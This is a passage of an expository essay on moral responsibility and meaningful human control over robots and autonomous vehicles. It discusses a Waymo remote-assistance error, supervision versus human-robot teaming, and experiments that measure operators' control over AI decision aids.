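The remote agent who wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals is a harder case. The agent had authority over the answer but not over the car, and according to Waymo, the software could reject the answer. Under Flemisch and colleagues' test, the agent can therefore be held responsible for the wrong answer at most.

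The agent's responsibility even for that depends on ability. If the picture clearly showed flashing lights and the agent had time to look, the agent would deserve some blame, and calling the agent a moral crumple zone would excuse a careless mistake. If the picture was blurred, or the agent had been trained to reply within a few seconds, whoever chose the picture and the target time would deserve more of the blame.

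The company's responsibility is easier to establish, because it can expect wrong answers even from careful people. Suppose 50 agents each answer 100 questions a day, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong. The company will get about five wrong answers a day. It can't predict who will give them, but it decides what its cars do with them, including whether a car needs a second opinion before passing a bus. Dismissing the agents who gave the wrong answers would leave the next day's total about the same.

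So far, this agent hasn't publicly become a moral crumple zone. The recalls and the federal inquiry concern the company and its software. A rescue team that loses a borrowed robot down a stairwell may get much less scrutiny, and everyone else involved could easily blame whoever held the joypad.

### The case for a named person

Designers may still have reason to make one person responsible. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, give two reasons to assign responsibility for a team's decisions to a human. The first is that guidelines contain vague terms such as "proportional", which people are thought to apply to particular situations better than machines do. The second is that people, unlike robots, are legal persons, so a human can be held to account for what the team does.

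Naming one responsible person also has a practical advantage. If six people share responsibility for a robot, each may assume another has checked the drop sensor. An operator who knows they will answer for a fall has a strong reason to check the sensor, and to refuse the mission if it doesn't work.

Naming a responsible operator only helps if the operator can refuse. With a name on a form, an injured person knows whom to ask, but that doesn't make the answer fair. It is probably best to name people for particular decisions before the mission and to give them what they need to make those decisions. One person might answer for sending the robot in, another for the speed limit and a third for steering. Germany's remote-driving rules similarly name a driver and make the company liable for accidents.

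Naming an organisation as responsible also creates more ways to enforce that responsibility. Methnani and colleagues list courts, professional bodies, elected politicians, independent auditors and public pressure. Most of these can change how a company designs its robots, which punishing one operator is unlikely to do.

### Supervising a robot or teaming with it

If an operator lacks the ability to meet their responsibility, a designer can reduce the responsibility or increase the ability. Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervision, the usual form of oversight, is poorly suited to increasing the operator's ability.

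A supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. Tsamados and colleagues find four weaknesses in this role:

- Supervisors lose track of the situation because they have little to do.
- A fixed division of tasks stops working when circumstances change.
- People come to trust a system too much after it has worked well for a long time.
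- Designers concentrate on performance and neglect legal and moral risks.

The first weakness can get worse. When operators who are out of practice respond badly to a failure, the organisation may conclude that people are unreliable and add more automation, which leaves the operators with even less to do. Tsamados and colleagues also point to the US Army's Patriot missile system, which has attacked friendly aircraft. The Army's investigation found that procedures for autonomous operation were unclear and that operators commonly lost track of what was in the air.

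They call supervision *negative control* because the human mainly corrects errors. In *positive control*, the human contributes to the system's behaviour all along, as a member of a team. Such a team needs four things, which might look like this on the search robot:

| Requirement | On the search robot |
|---|---|
| A shared understanding of tasks, roles and limits | The map marks the sheet as "obstacle, material unknown" |
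| Communication in both directions | The operator labels it "plastic", and the software updates its route |
| Commitment to an action | The robot keeps to the agreed speed until somebody changes it |
| Conventions that develop with practice | The team always stops just past a curtain to check the floor |

A supervisor could also correct the map, but might not look at it until the robot had stopped. In the teaming version, the operator would already know what the software was unsure about. Commitment also helps safety, because a robot that departs from an agreed action may have a fault.

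Tsamados and colleagues made their argument about AI based on foundation models, large models trained on vast amounts of data. These systems can do many things, and their exact behaviour is hard to predict, so a designer can't list in advance every occasion on which a supervisor should step in. The argument is stronger for a humanoid robot that follows spoken instructions than for the search robot's route planner, which is simpler and may be better suited to supervision.

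The evidence for teaming is thin. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 experiments, most of them laboratory simulations and games, and accept that researchers need to test teams in real settings over longer periods. They also acknowledge that research on teaming has not identified clear ways to assess whether a team acts legally. Teaming might even make responsibility harder to assign. If the operator labels the sheet, the software picks the speed and a shared habit determines where the robot stops, a fall has several causes and nobody is obviously responsible. Good teamwork can increase an operator's ability, but someone still has to assign responsibility.

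### Sharing authority without sharing responsibility

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that robots can have ability and authority but consider responsibility purely human. If they are right, humans must bear all the responsibility even when a robot shares the authority.

Suppose a search robot's software takes control for three seconds and stops the robot at a stairwell. The software has authority for those three seconds, but nobody could sensibly blame or punish it if it stopped the robot under a collapsing ceiling instead. The manufacturer might be responsible for how the software recognises danger, and the rescue service for switching on that function in a building that was about to collapse. The operator could be responsible for what happens next, once they have had time to look at the camera image.

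This works as long as somebody understood what they were authorising. It becomes difficult if the software learns from experience and does something its designers could not reasonably have expected. The designers could answer for releasing an unpredictable robot, but that is a more general fault than causing a particular accident. One remedy is to give a robot authority only over actions that a particular person is prepared to answer for, though this would rule out some useful robots.

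People may also feel less responsible for decisions they have delegated, even if they are still responsible under the rules. Van den Bosch and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which medical experts tended to distance themselves from an AI system's decisions, despite instructions to stay critical. An operator who feels that the robot made the choice has less reason to check it, which further reduces their control.

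### Measuring human control

To measure whether a design gives people meaningful control, Van den Bosch and colleagues divided such control into three parts: whether people feel in control, whether the team follows external guidelines, and whether its decisions match the person's own moral values.

They tested these measures in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of beds. In a computer simulation, 21 people without medical training played a doctor during a pandemic. In each round they had to send 16 patients to intensive care, a hospital ward or home, with only three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Everyone first worked alone, then used three arrangements in random order:

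- In the **advice** arrangement, an AI system gave information and a recommendation, and the participant decided.
- In the **division** arrangement, the participant assigned some patients to the system.
- In the **autonomy** arrangement, the system decided for every patient, using the guidelines and values that the participant had stated beforehand.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants' ratings of their own control | No significant difference |
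| Decisions that followed the guidelines | Most common with division, then advice, and significantly less common with autonomy |
| Match with participants' own values | Close to zero in every arrangement |
| Moral load, or the effort of making moral choices | Lowest with autonomy |

The second row is the strongest evidence that the arrangement matters. The three arrangements came in random order, so practice is unlikely to explain the differences between them. Practice could explain why people did worse alone, since they always worked alone first.

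Following guidelines is still only weak evidence of control, as Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge, because a team can follow them by luck. The expert who judged the decisions also assessed each patient separately, without considering how many beds were left, so a participant who sensibly saved a bed for a sicker patient could lose marks. The measure of moral values failed altogether, probably because people's answers to direct questions about age or marital status had little to do with how they chose between patients.

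According to the study's abstract, participants could exercise more control with advice or division, but their ratings don't establish this (p was about 0.10), and the sample was small enough to miss a real difference. Such ratings may also be a poor guide to actual control. People steering a warehouse robot arm, for example, felt equally in control of two systems with very different shares of authority.

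Verhagen relies less on feelings. After consulting five experts, he adapted a method called the cascade, which scores several aspects of control and takes the lowest as the result. He illustrates it with two imaginary operators of a firefighting robot:

| Aspect | Overloaded operator | Inexperienced operator |
|---|---|---|
| Exertion of control | 3 | 3 |
| Involvement | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding of the robot | 4 | 2 |
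| Interaction with the robot | 0 | 2 |
| Understanding of moral responsibility | 4 | 2 |
| **Result** | **0** | **2** |

An average would rank the overloaded operator above the inexperienced one, at 2.8 against 2.4. Taking the lowest score makes more sense, because understanding the robot doesn't help someone who has no time to stop it. The separate scores are also useful because the overloaded operator has one problem, which a lighter workload might solve, while the inexperienced operator needs training in three areas.

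Verhagen then tried the method on 72 people, who each supervised two simulated firefighting robots. For each decision, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a victim, the robots predicted how morally sensitive it was on a scale from 0 to 6. One robot made the decisions rated up to 3.5, the other made those rated up to 5, and each passed the rest to the participant. Participants could take back any decision.

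| | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the robot passed to the human | 71% | 19% |
| Average score for human control | 51% | 47% |

The difference in control was statistically significant but small, and the scoring may have produced part of it. Participants lost marks if they let a robot keep a decision rated 4.2 or more, the point at which people in an earlier survey became uncomfortable with a machine deciding. The less autonomous robot never kept such decisions, so participants couldn't lose marks this way with it. With the more autonomous robot, they took back only 27 percent of these decisions on average.

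Some participants saw the possible consequences of each option when a robot allocated a decision. They took back more decisions than the others, but their overall control scores were not significantly higher. A better explanation may prompt people to use their authority without removing other limits on their control, such as time pressure or a poor understanding of the robot.

Only 53 percent of participants noticed a difference between the two robots, although one handed over nearly four times as many decisions as the other. That finding doesn't depend on how Verhagen scored control. It raises a concern about any robot whose authority varies, because operators who don't know how much a robot is deciding can't tell how closely to watch it.
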